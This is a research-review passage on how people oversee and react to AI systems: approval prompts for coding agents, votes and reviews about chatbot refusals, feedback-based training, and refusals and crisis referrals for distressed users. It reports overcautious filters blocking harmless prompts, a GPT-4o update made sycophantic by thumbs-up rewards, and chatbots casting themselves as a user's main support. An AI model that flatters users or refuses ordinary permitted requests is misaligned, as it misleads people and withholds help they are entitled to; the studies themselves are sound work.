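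Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a gap that chance could easily explain. Reviewing code afterwards is a poor substitute for checking actions, because a command can expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. However, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, reported checking four of the seven kinds of action more closely, perhaps because a diff gives them something concrete to look at before they approve.

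Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. This does not mean that hearing about problems makes people careless, since people who give agents more freedom may, for example, also run into more problems.

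Both surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Wu and colleagues also note that approving a familiar or low-risk action without looking closely can be sensible. They did not ask which commands people had approved in advance.

### Prompts in plain language

People may check prompts better when they can understand them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant. The assistant took 18 actions over a day, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any money, data or recipient involved.

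Participants who had to decide on every action approved 94% of the necessary ones but only 40% of the unrequested ones, so they were not simply approving everything. They approved 21% of requests to post publicly that the user was travelling, but 88% of requests to call the airport and confirm a flight. Some approvals were probably deliberate, since many people would welcome such a call.

Another group set rules in advance for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. They could allow the actions, forbid them or be asked each time, and they chose to be asked for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw an average of 11 prompts instead of 18, but this evidently did not make them stricter, as 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead, mostly because participants approved them. Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed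 in other ways.

Yan's participants rejected 60% of unrequested actions when asked about everything, while Anthropic's testers rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands. This gap doesn't show that plain language made the difference, because the people, tasks and actions were all different. Yan's sessions also lasted only about 11 minutes, too short to show how people would respond to the same prompts after a month.

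### Four explanations for near-automatic approval

People who approve almost everything may be habituated to the prompts, or they may trust the agent for good reason. They may also be in a hurry or unable to understand what the prompts say. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Habituation | With the same task and deadline, people miss more dangerous commands after many prompts, and fewer again after a break or a change in the prompt's appearance. |
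| Justified trust | People approve safe requests quickly but still catch dangerous ones, and they become stricter if the agent starts making mistakes. |
| Time pressure | People catch more dangerous commands when they have more time, even after many prompts. |
| Prompts they cannot understand | People miss dangerous commands from the first prompt, even with plenty of time, and cannot explain what the commands would do. A plain description helps immediately. |

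Justified trust probably accounts for many approvals, because most commands are routine. It is less convincing for the testers, who missed most of the dangerous commands. Still, it can be reasonable not to read prompts if dangerous commands are rare enough. If reading a prompt took five seconds and one command in 10,000 were dangerous, a user would spend about 14 hours reading for each dangerous command caught. That would be worthwhile to stop a command from wiping a drive with no backup, but not to save a temporary file.

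The evidence for habituation is that the testers' figure fell from 17% to 5% and that some developers say they have become less careful. Both findings are consistent with the three-week experiment with risky apps, in which people heeded warnings less and less. But neither finding separates the effect of repetition from that of tiredness or differences between people. The evidence for time pressure comes mainly from interviews, since none of these studies gave people different deadlines.

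Prompts like the one from Codex are hard to understand, and uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the incident reports. But professional testers could presumably have recognized a clearly dangerous command if they had read it. Unreadable prompts might still have contributed indirectly, if people had learned from them long before the test that reading prompts was a waste of time.

An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly varying the number of prompts before a dangerous command, the time available and whether the prompt shows raw code or a plain description. Some participants could work with an agent that had already made mistakes, to see whether their trust changed. Researchers would also need to record how often people reject safe requests, because someone who rejects everything would catch every danger. Eye tracking could distinguish people who never looked at the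 command from those who looked but did not understand it.

Wu and colleagues propose testing whether previews of an action's effects lead to better decisions, and whether people review requests less closely as they receive more of them in a session.

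## Votes, reviews and protests in deployed systems

Votes, app reviews and public protests record people's opinions, while logs of approval prompts record only what people clicked. These opinions concern requests that people chose to make themselves, but they come only from those who made the effort to respond.

### Refusals in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, read replies from two AI models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each based on a single prompt. Pasch left out longer conversations because follow-up messages, such as attempts to talk a model out of a refusal, would have made the votes harder to interpret.

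To find refusals, Pasch searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "as an AI model", then labelled 3,500 replies by hand from the comparisons that contained them. Pasch trained a classifier on these labels and used it to sort every reply in the data. It chose the right category for 88% of labelled replies that were not used in training. Ethical refusals give law, safety or propriety as the reason, while technical refusals give a lack of information or ability. Replies that begin with either kind of reservation but go on to attempt the task have separate categories, which Pasch calls disclaimers.

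| Reply | Share of replies | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ethical refusals lost about six times as often as they won. Disclaimers did much better than refusals, so voters seem to mind a reservation far less when the model then attempts the task.

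Models that refuse often might also be worse in other ways, so Pasch ran a regression that controlled for which two models were competing, what kind of reply the rival gave, how long both replies were and how closely they matched the prompt. Compared with an ordinary answer, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by an estimated 37.5 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.4. The larger figure cannot be literally true, since ordinary answers win only 36% of the time. It arose because Pasch used a linear model, which can predict chances below zero. Even so, the penalty was clearly larger for ethical refusals than for technical ones.

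Pasch suggests that ethical refusals may seem patronizing, but the votes do not establish this because the category includes refusals with no ethical argument. Pasch's example is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", in reply to a question about hacking. The results therefore cannot distinguish a dislike of moralizing from a dislike of being refused. Li and colleagues found that most of the models they tested usually justified their refusals on ethical grounds, but they put refusals without a reason in a separate group. Together, the two studies do not show that chatbots favour the justification users like least.

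The gap between technical and ethical refusals may also be partly due to the replies they were compared with. A technical refusal often concerns something no model could do well, such as giving today's gold price without live data, so the other model's answer may be an obvious guess. An ethical refusal is more often compared with a reply that gives the user exactly what they wanted.

The 4% win rate comes from comparisons in which one model refused and the other answered. It leaves out requests so dangerous that both models refused, so it is weak evidence of how people feel when every chatbot turns them down. Arena voters also see the answer beside the refusal, and may therefore be more annoyed than someone who uses a single chatbot and sees only the refusal.

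### Serious requests and longer refusals

Pasch checked whether voters were more tolerant of refusals when a request was clearly harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects subjects such as violence, hate and crime, flagged 30% of the prompts that led to ethical refusals. The others often involved minor matters such as jokes or cheating in video games. Refusals won 11% of votes and lost 43% on flagged prompts, compared with 7% won and 55% lost on the rest.

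Pasch concludes that people accept refusals more readily when the request is plainly inappropriate. Another possible explanation is that both models probably refuse more often on flagged prompts, and a refusal has a better chance against another refusal than against an answer. The comparison did not account for the other model's reply. Ties were also more common on flagged prompts (45% against 38%), as would be expected if both models had refused. Even on flagged prompts, refusals lost about four times as often as they won.

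Longer ethical refusals won more often. Their win rate was 9 points higher for each standard deviation of added length, after controlling for the models and the rival's reply. It was 1.6 points higher for a similar increase in how closely the refusal matched the prompt's subject. This fits the experiments in which people preferred refusals that gave a reason. However, longer refusals may also contain more useful information, and raters tend to prefer longer replies anyway. Length made no clear difference to the win rate of technical refusals.

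### How votes reach training

Developers can use Arena votes to train their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that 61.4% of the site's data went to companies with proprietary models. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% lifted its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a related benchmark. The experiment did not test refusals separately, but if voters penalize refusals, a model trained on their votes could learn to refuse less, including when it should refuse.

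Companies also collect reactions from their own users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta did this with the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from its chatbot:

1. The researchers labelled each reply 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not.
2. They trained a reward model on a million of these examples to predict how likely a reply was to get a heart.
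3. They had the chatbot write several replies to each prompt, scored them with the reward model and trained the chatbot towards the best one.

Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart, so someone who finds a refusal reasonable and moves on produces the same label, 0, as someone who is furious. People give hearts to refusals even less often than to ordinary answers, and the reward model can learn to score refusals lower as a result. Han and colleagues found that it sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals. They tried using a safety classifier to remove the examples responsible, but this helped only slightly, so they kept the examples and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract them.

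The researchers then compared three versions of the chatbot in live use, with at least a million prompts each. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to helpfulness and 0.3 to safety, and the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Compared with the version that ignored hearts, the version with a weight of 0.1 had a 9.7% higher rate of hearts and a 4% lower helpfulness score. With a weight of 0.3, the rate of hearts was 28% higher and the helpfulness score 16% lower. Safety scores also fell, by a similar amount in both versions. These declines are hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's introduction that the models gained hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety.

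The safety reward may protect some refusals better than others. Each reward had its own set of prompts, and the safety prompts were adversarial, written to provoke harmful replies. A refusal of an openly dangerous request would therefore earn credit for safety, but a justified refusal in an ordinary conversation might be scored only on its chance of getting a heart. The researchers also penalized the chatbot for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, which limits how much any reward can change it.

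Several of the public reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested gave their highest scores to direct refusals when the user's motive was malicious, so not all reward models discourage refusals. What a model learns depends on whose judgements the developer collects and how much weight it gives them.

Checks before release can catch what training gets wrong, but they did not stop an update in April 2025 that made OpenAI's GPT-4o too eager to please. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly" off, but it did well in a trial with a small number of users, and the company released it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update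 three days after the release was complete.

That episode concerned flattery, but users may also dislike refusals, as they may dislike honest disagreement, at the moment they need them. OpenAI's safety tests, which could already block a release, focused on direct harm by malicious users. They would probably have caught a model that had stopped refusing to help with weapons, but they didn't check whether a model still told people when they were wrong. OpenAI has since said that it will also block releases over problems such as deception, unreliability and personality, even when users like the new model.

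### App reviews

App reviews come from a broader public than Arena votes. AlMulla, Assi and Hassan (2025), in *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps*, studied 1,035,342 Google Play reviews of 171 apps that generate text, images, audio or video. A 2026 revision extended the data to February of that year. The researchers removed very short reviews, then used AI to discard uninformative ones and assign one topic to each of the rest.

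One topic was "Content Policy & Censorship", which covers rules about users' data as well as filters on what the apps produce. The researchers read a sample of roughly 95 reviews on this topic, of which 55% were dissatisfied and 28% were positive. Among the reviews that mentioned filters, 77% expressed frustration. The most common complaint, at 29%, was that a filter had blocked a harmless prompt, and one user reported warnings during "the most normal conversations". Another 23% objected that censorship kept them from creating mature or violent stories, while 6% said moderation let too much through.

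These percentages are based on very few reviews. Even if all 95 had mentioned filters, the 95% confidence interval for the 77% would run from about 69% to 85%. It is unclear whether the 6% refers to the whole sample or only to reviews that mentioned filters, but it is about six people at most. The 77% may also include some of these people, since a person can be frustrated with a filter for being too weak.

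The two main complaints need different remedies. A more accurate filter would satisfy people whose harmless prompts were blocked, but it wouldn't help people who want to write violent stories, because they object to the rule itself.

In a comparison of 59 apps available from both Google and Apple, content policy was the main topic of only 2.2% of Google Play reviews and 5.5% of App Store reviews. These figures leave out reviews that mentioned a filter but were mostly about something else. Reviewers who wrote mainly about content policy gave low ratings, averaging 2.5 stars out of 5 on Google Play and 2.4 on the App Store.

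The complaints have also changed, according to AlMulla and colleagues, who sampled reviews from three periods. Early reviewers worried mostly about privacy and what happened to their data. Later reviewers were more concerned with censorship and bias, and requests for looser moderation grew faster than requests for stricter moderation. This may simply be because people who had come to rely on an app for fiction or role-play ran into its limits more often.

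### Comments on Sora

Reviews of an app seldom explain what would have made a restriction acceptable. In *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*, Shen, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) looked for such explanations in 254 comments on 41 videos from Sora, OpenAI's platform for making and sharing AI-generated video. Commenters complained that Sora blocked innocent videos without explaining why, that they could not appeal, and that the rules kept changing, with one writing, "AI allowed this yesterday but not today."

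Shen and colleagues conclude that many users objected to how opaque moderation was, not to moderation itself. They cite commenters who enforced their own standards by criticizing videos that used celebrities' faces without consent or disrespected the dead. But another commenter wanted "no more content violations", and some users shared ways around the filters. The people who defended standards may not have been the ones who complained about the rules.

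The researchers give no counts for these views, so "many" is their judgement. They chose 41 videos with at least ten comments each, or at least 410 comments in total. They left out comments they considered too short to be useful, and people who are content with the rules have little reason to write long ones.

Still, reactance theory would predict the complaints about inconsistency. Sora could respond to them without loosening its rules, by saying which rule a video had broken, announcing changes in advance and letting people appeal.

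### Restrictions imposed on existing users

A new restriction takes away something users already had, whereas a filter that was there when they joined is part of the product they chose. The companion app Replika imposed such a restriction in 2023 when it removed erotic role-play. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarizes a case study by Ciriello and colleagues in which users experienced the sudden change as the death of their companion. They described grief and betrayal, and questioned whether the company should have so much control over the relationship.

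Other companies have imposed different limits. In 2025, ChatGPT began routing some sensitive conversations to another model, and Character.AI, a service for talking with AI characters, has limited its use by minors. Replika's users lost a kind of conversation, while routing takes away control over which model replies and an age limit takes away some or all access, so reactions to one limit may not predict reactions to the others. For example, a user might not notice the routing unless the new model writes in a different tone.

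The best-documented protest was over the removal of a model, which was not itself a safety measure. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. Lai analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts over nine days. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o, often as a friend or source of comfort, and 13%, including some of the same posts, described depending on it for work or other practical purposes.

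The protest is a useful comparison because it shows how people react when a company removes a choice without consulting them. One person wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai used lists of words and phrases to find 72 posts that explicitly described losing a choice or used coercive language such as "forced". Of these, 31% also made demands about rights, consent or a say in decisions, compared with 15% of the other posts. The share was 52% among the 31 posts with the most coercive language. The 72 posts were not significantly more likely than the others to express grief or betrayal.

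In the abstract, Lai calls the loss of choice a key catalyst that turned individual complaints into a collective protest. The evidence is weak. Two kinds of language tend to occur in the same posts, but people who say a company forced something on them are likely to mention their rights anyway. The 52% represents only 16 posts. The analysis also treated every post as independent, although ten accounts wrote 28% of them, so a few people who habitually use both kinds of language could have produced much of the pattern.

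Attachment was also a far more common theme than explicit complaints about choice, though the word lists missed some of those complaints. Users who felt they had lost a friend might have been just as upset after a long consultation. A company that restricts a companion chatbot for safety reasons should therefore not expect advance notice or a good explanation to prevent all the distress. Notice would at least give people time to prepare, and one protester regretted not getting to say goodbye.

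Restoring GPT-4o was an easy remedy for OpenAI because it had not removed the model to prevent harm. When a company restricts something for safety, restoring the choice may defeat the purpose. The company can still offer other choices, such as when to switch or whether to keep a copy of past conversations.

### Who votes, reviews and posts

Each of these sources overrepresents certain people. Arena voters chose to spend time comparing AI models, and some may write prompts to see whether a model will refuse. Meta's users tend to give hearts in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, often as a way of saying goodbye. The share of app reviews that discussed content policy peaked around 2023 and 2026. AlMulla and colleagues think people write about moderation mainly when they run into a problem with it. People who opposed #Keep4o, or didn't care about it, had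 little reason to use the hashtag.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a share *x* of the people who encounter a filter are frustrated by it, and that they are *k* times as likely as the others to mention it in a review. The share of frustrated people among those reviewers is then

*kx* / (*kx* + 1 − *x*)

The table gives the value of *x* that would produce the 77% found in app reviews:

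| How much likelier frustrated people are to write (*k*) | Share of all affected users who are frustrated (*x*) |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 77% |
| 10 times | 25% |
| 50 times | 6% |

Nobody knows the value of *k*, so the reviews could reflect widespread frustration or a small, vocal minority. They could even understate frustration if the angriest people delete the app without leaving a review.

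Someone who thinks a refusal is fair and asks about something else usually leaves no vote, review or post. People protected by a refusal are even less likely to leave one. If Sora declines to make a humiliating video of a real person, that person will probably never know, while the user who wanted the video may complain.

Changes in the number of complaints are more informative than the number itself. If complaints double in the week after a filter changes, while the number of users stays the same, the filter is a likely cause, because the kinds of people who write reviews probably don't change much in a week. This comparison is less reliable once a protest has begun, because a popular hashtag encourages posts from people who would otherwise have kept quiet.

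### Whether people leave

Usage data avoid some of these problems because they include people who never express an opinion. Kireyev analyzed chat logs and found that people were often less likely to send another message after a refusal, but someone who ends a conversation may still use the product.

Han and colleagues examined whether new users of Meta's chatbot were still active 8 to 14 days after they started. When the rate of thumbs-down ratings on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 7% lower. If half of new users would otherwise have stayed, this would reduce the share to about 48%. The link is modest and may not be causal, since people who find a chatbot useless would both rate it badly and leave. People also give a thumbs-down for many reasons besides refusals.

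Lai found few stories in the #Keep4o posts of people moving to another service, although one user wrote about getting used to Google's Gemini. Lai draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" (leaving) and "voice" (staying to demand change), and suggests that users saw their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model, so leaving would not have brought it back. That may be true of the protesters, but the posts do not show how many people left. Those who had already left had less reason to campaign for GPT-4o's return, so many of them would not have posted under the hashtag.

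A company could measure how many users leave because of a restriction by introducing it for randomly chosen groups at different times and comparing how many in each group remain active. If the company considers a delay too risky, it could instead compare cases just on either side of the restriction's cut-off. For an age limit, researchers could compare users just under 18 with users who have just turned 18, though some will have lied about their age. For routing, they could compare conversations that only just triggered the switch with conversations that almost did.

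Even this would not reveal where people went. After the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users tried to recreate their companion on another service, according to research by Jaime Banks that Lai describes. If people respond to a safety restriction the same way, some may move to a service with weaker safeguards, and the first company would see in its logs only that they had stopped using its product.

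## Interviews and surveys on refusals to people in distress

Usage logs rarely show why someone stopped writing, so researchers have to ask people in distress what refusals mean to them. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people in the United States, of whom 32 had used AI models for mental health support and 21 were mental health professionals. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Their definition of refusal includes replies that steer the conversation elsewhere.

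Only 13 of the 32 users had received a refusal themselves. Everyone in the survey rated refusals in written scenarios from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 as neutral. Professionals' ratings averaged 4.07 and users' averaged 3.64. Across both groups, the average was 4.07 for long-term effects and 3.49 for short-term ones.

These ratings are weak evidence. The paper reports no significance tests, and a gap of 0.43 points between such small groups (*d* of about 0.23) could easily be due to chance. The groups also rated different scenarios, because users saw ones matching their own chatbot use while professionals were assigned theirs at random. The long-term ratings were guesses about how someone in a scenario would feel days or months later. Tang and colleagues based the scenarios on 11 news articles and seven social media posts, mostly about bad experiences, which probably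 lowered the ratings.

### From expectations to aftermath

The interviews are more informative. Tang and colleagues use them to divide the experience of a refusal into five phases, starting before the chatbot refuses anything. One man had read newspaper articles about people who talked to AI characters, and came to think of ChatGPT as a friend. When it declined to discuss something, he was furious: "how dare you? You're my friend". Reactance theory would predict his anger, since he had believed he could talk to it about anything. Several professionals wanted chatbots to explain their limits early. One compared this to telling new patients that a therapist must act if they seem likely to kill themselves.

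In the second phase, something the user writes triggers the refusal. A man over 65 remarked that one drink now made him tired, which had not happened when he was young. The chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He had thought he was chatting about getting older, and he began to worry about what would happen to what he had told it. Users wanted chatbots to ask what they meant before refusing. The professionals said that a clinician would do this even with an alarming request. One professional discussed a user who had asked where to find methamphetamine, and imagined that the user's landlord might accept the drug instead of rent. A chatbot that refused without asking would not find this out, even if it was right to refuse.

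The third phase is the wording of the refusal. One woman, who used chatbots for companionship and to save energy because of a disability, felt ashamed the first time she received a flat refusal. Yet she came to prefer these "hard" refusals to "soft" ones that changed the subject, because "they're easy to identify" and she could tell that something she had written had triggered the system. She described soft refusals as "camouflaged", with stock phrases hidden in paragraphs that seemed to continue the conversation. Participants in the rating experiments liked partial compliance best, but they saw it only once and had no relationship with the chatbot. One woman's preference does not overturn those ratings, but it is a reason to repeat the experiments with regular users.

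The fourth phase is the referral that often ends a refusal. The man who thought of ChatGPT as a friend was angry and sad when it told him to seek help. Later he decided that it "did the right thing" and wished he had listened sooner. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, and thought this was partly why he had come to accept the advice. A satisfaction survey on the night of the conversation would have recorded his anger but not his later change of mind.

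The last phase is what happens after the refusal. One man felt "kind of betrayed" when a chatbot would not help him in an online dispute. He later told himself it was only a machine trying to be safe, "but I still felt like nobody could help me". Another user took the same questions from ChatGPT to Google's Gemini. The professionals pointed out that human helpers also upset people, for example by calling the police when a client seems about to attempt suicide, but can try to rebuild trust afterwards. The professionals doubted that a chatbot could do this.

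A sample of six users is too small to show how common these reactions are, and people with striking experiences may have been more likely to volunteer.

### Why people turn down crisis lines

People who confide in a chatbot are often avoiding the help it recommends. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. Of these, 32% said they had no professional or friend available at the time, 33% feared that other people would judge them, and 26% did not want to be a burden. A referral to a phone line gives people a stranger to talk to, but it may not ease their fear of being judged or of being a burden.

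The woman who preferred hard refusals also had fears about crisis lines. She worried that if she called 988, the US crisis line, without needing to, police might come to check on her. She said the service had once checked her location, which felt like an invasion of privacy. Her fears have some basis, as Tang and colleagues note that when crisis lines detect an imminent risk, they may trace the caller or have police sent without the person's agreement.

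Other people find a referral patronizing. The man who had mentioned his drinking felt "infantilized" because he already knew that doctors existed. A recommendation to see a therapist also reminds people who cannot afford one of what they lack. The woman with a disability found even mild suggestions, such as taking a walk outside, "ableist" and said they could make her distress worse.

Fear of the police may be less common than the belief that calling won't help. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* reports a study with 74 participants. Asked why they might not use crisis lines in future, 49 said the lines would not help, 26 said they could handle things on their own and 17 did not want the police involved. The 25 who had called a crisis line before rated its helpfulness 1.12 out of 5 on average. This seems to conflict with research cited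 by Ajmani and colleagues, which found that helplines reduce callers' immediate risk. Callers may be safer after a call without feeling that it helped, or people with bad experiences may have been overrepresented among these 25.

How people respond to a referral also depends on what they think of its source. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* reports interviews with 15 users of digital mental health programmes, 11 of whom had received emergency numbers. One was glad to have the numbers on troubled nights, while another called them "boilerplate". People who found the programme helpful tended to welcome the numbers, and people who were frustrated with it thought them insincere. People may therefore respond poorly to any recommendation from a chatbot that has just refused to talk to them.

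### The clinicians' case for referring anyway

Most of the professionals Tang and colleagues interviewed still supported referrals. Citing the medical principle of doing no harm, they argued that nobody can be sure what a chatbot will say to a suicidal person or how that person will interpret it, whereas a trained human can observe someone's mood and respond to it. One professional conceded that a phone number alone could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them". Another accepted that risk because people can misread any reply, and saw no safer default than sending them to a human.

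This argument is strongest when the user can reach a human. In *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) object that some people have no workable alternative, and that stock referrals protect developers from lawsuits more than they protect users. They give the example of a teenager who talks about their distress for the first time, receives a standard helpline message and decides not to try again. They want chatbots to act like the teachers, religious leaders and others who are trained to notice a crisis, calm the person and help them find suitable care.

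That paper is a commentary and tests none of this. Its authors include everyone who wrote the study by Ajmani and colleagues, so the two are not independent. Several of them worked for Microsoft, which makes chatbots and could benefit from the legal protection they propose for developers who follow agreed guidelines.

The two sides agree more than they seem to. Kaveladze and colleagues still want chatbots to recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the user objects, and to tell users that human support is more reliable. Some of the professionals saw chatbots as a kind of first aid, and one suggested asking people whether they would rather call 988 or text a crisis service. The two sides disagree mainly about how much support a chatbot should give before the person reaches someone else.

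Evidence is mixed on how well chatbots do in a crisis. In the study by Ajmani and colleagues, 79% of people were satisfied with the conversation they described. In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a survey of patients seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital, 82 of the 121 who had used a chatbot in a personal crisis (68%) found it unhelpful. The difference may come from who took part. The hospital survey may have missed people whom a chatbot had helped enough, since they might not be looking for a therapist. Ajmani and colleagues recruited through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, which may have attracted people with a good experience to report. Neither figure measures safety, since people can be satisfied with bad advice.

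### Abrupt refusal as a possible harm

Some researchers think that a chatbot can psychologically harm people who are already distressed if it abruptly ends an emotional conversation for safety reasons. In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Yang Ni and Tong Yang call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm". The harm is secondary because it comes from the protective measure rather than the original problem.

Ni and Yang base their argument on an analogy with therapy. People who confide in an attentive chatbot may come to feel safe with it and even attached to it. Therapists consider it unethical to end treatment without a transition, because patients can experience this as abandonment. Ni and Yang expect a chatbot's refusal to have similar effects, including shame, isolation and less willingness to seek help, particularly among people with a history of rejection or trauma. They acknowledge that a conversation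 with a chatbot is not therapy, since it lacks shared goals, informed consent and professional accountability.

The evidence so far consists of users' descriptions, including an anonymized post on the social network RedNote. Ni and Yang present the idea as a framework for others to test. Interviews by Tang and colleagues support part of it, because several users felt rejected or ashamed. The interviews do not establish lasting harm, and one of the angriest users later agreed with the referral. People who receive these messages are often already in crisis, so some would have felt worse later whatever the chatbot said.

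It is also unclear whether the abruptness of a refusal hurts people. If it does, a gradual change of subject should be gentler than a flat refusal. The woman who preferred hard refusals thought soft ones might be gentler for newcomers, but she found them worse. Losing the chatbot's usual voice may have upset her, however smoothly it happened.

Ni and Yang propose a Compassionate Completion Standard, under which the chatbot would explain its limits in advance, acknowledge the person's feelings, say plainly that a safety rule applies and offer two to four options. It would also tell the user that the limit is not their fault, then help plan the next step. Much of this matches what users told Tang and colleagues they wanted. But someone in immediate danger may need a telephone number before a conversation about rules, and the standard's closing message, which invites the person to come back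 and "keep building on what's working", could encourage reliance on the chatbot.

Nobody appears to have tested the standard on users. Researchers could compare it with an ordinary referral without cutting anyone off, then ask people some days later how they felt and whether they had sought help. The standard combines so many changes that a good result would not show which ones mattered.

### What chatbots do when a user declines help

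Current chatbots may end conversations with people in distress less often than the idea of abrupt refusal suggests. In a September 2026 test by Nepal and colleagues, most of the 17 chatbots nearly always offered to keep talking after a user turned down a referral. The user's side of all 2,550 conversations was scripted, so the test does not show how people respond.

The script opened with one of 15 statements, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act that day. When the chatbot first recommended outside help, the script replied with a refusal such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." It kept refusing as long as the chatbot still recommended outside help, up to ten refusals, and then changed the subject to medieval history. Nepal and colleagues defined persistence as the number of refusals after which the chatbot still recommended help. Average persistence ranged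 from 0.01 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Persistence is only one part of a good response, as four of the chatbots illustrate:

| Chatbot | Still recommending help after ten refusals | Asked about the user's safety (share of replies to refusals) | Recommended help again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 2% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66% | 97% | 89% |
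| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 84% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 76% |

Gemini kept repeating the referral but almost never asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the referral at once, though it always asked about safety and usually returned to the referral later. Claude acknowledged its limitations in only 1% of its replies to refusals. Across all 17 chatbots, those that dropped the referral sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which is the opposite of what suicide-prevention training teaches lay helpers to do.

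The chatbots were more persistent when the disclosure was more severe. On average, they kept recommending help through 4.3 of the user's refusals when the user intended to act, compared with 3.0 when the user expressed a passive wish to be dead. They were also more likely to raise the subject again later (68% of conversations, compared with 40%). But the choice of chatbot mattered far more than the severity of the disclosure.

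Newer versions persisted less than older ones in all five product lines that Nepal and colleagues could compare, and in OpenAI's two lines persistence fell by about half. The data don't show why. Developers might have wanted to avoid nagging people, or the change might be a side effect of other training.

More persistence would not necessarily be better. One person in the study by Ajmani and colleagues became frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling. But giving up after a person declines once ignores the possibility that they are undecided. A chatbot could instead ask what is stopping them. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) describes research outside chatbots in which identifying and addressing people's particular obstacles showed promise for increasing the use of crisis services.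 The chatbots in the test asked about obstacles in only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help.

Real users may also get different responses because they explain their reluctance or change their minds, while the script used the same lines every time. Nepal and colleagues also accessed the chatbots through a developer interface, without the extra instructions and safety features that consumer apps may include.

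### Whether people seek the recommended help

None of the 53 people in the study by Ajmani and colleagues reported contacting a helpline after the conversation they described, even when the chatbot had repeatedly recommended one. Such referrals could still work sometimes, since the study does not report how many people received one. If 20 people did, for example, and 14% of referred users generally call, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the 20 called. Only four people described active suicidal thoughts, and others may reasonably have decided that a crisis line was not meant for them.

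After talking to the chatbot, 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer, and another 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested. Counting only helpline calls would have missed all of this. But the study had no comparison group, and some of these people already had a therapist, so they might have sought help without the chatbot.

The closest count of actual calls comes from search advertising. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) describes an advertisement for the US crisis line that ran for 16 days in 2019, aimed at people who searched for terms related to suicide. Google displayed it 16,505 times. People clicked on it 664 times and made 101 calls, which is 15% of clicks but 0.6% of displays. The rate per person may be higher, because one person could see the advertisement several times. This part of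 the research had no control group, so it is unclear whether some callers would have found the number anyway.

In a second campaign, in Australia, people whose searches explicitly expressed suicidal thoughts clicked on 3.5% of the advertisements, while people searching for help clicked on 6.3%. Nepal and colleagues cite similar evidence that people with more severe symptoms tend to be less willing to seek help. The people for whom crisis referrals are mainly intended may therefore be among the least likely to follow them.

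People seem more likely to act on a referral when a person makes it, although the comparison is rough. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of 24 studies, describes research by Gould and colleagues on people who had called a US crisis line. Among suicidal callers and others in crisis who received a referral, 44% later used mental health care. These people had already been willing to call a stranger, and those already in treatment were more likely to use care afterwards. Even so, more than half of those referred did not use care, mainly because of attitudes, cost and practical obstacles.

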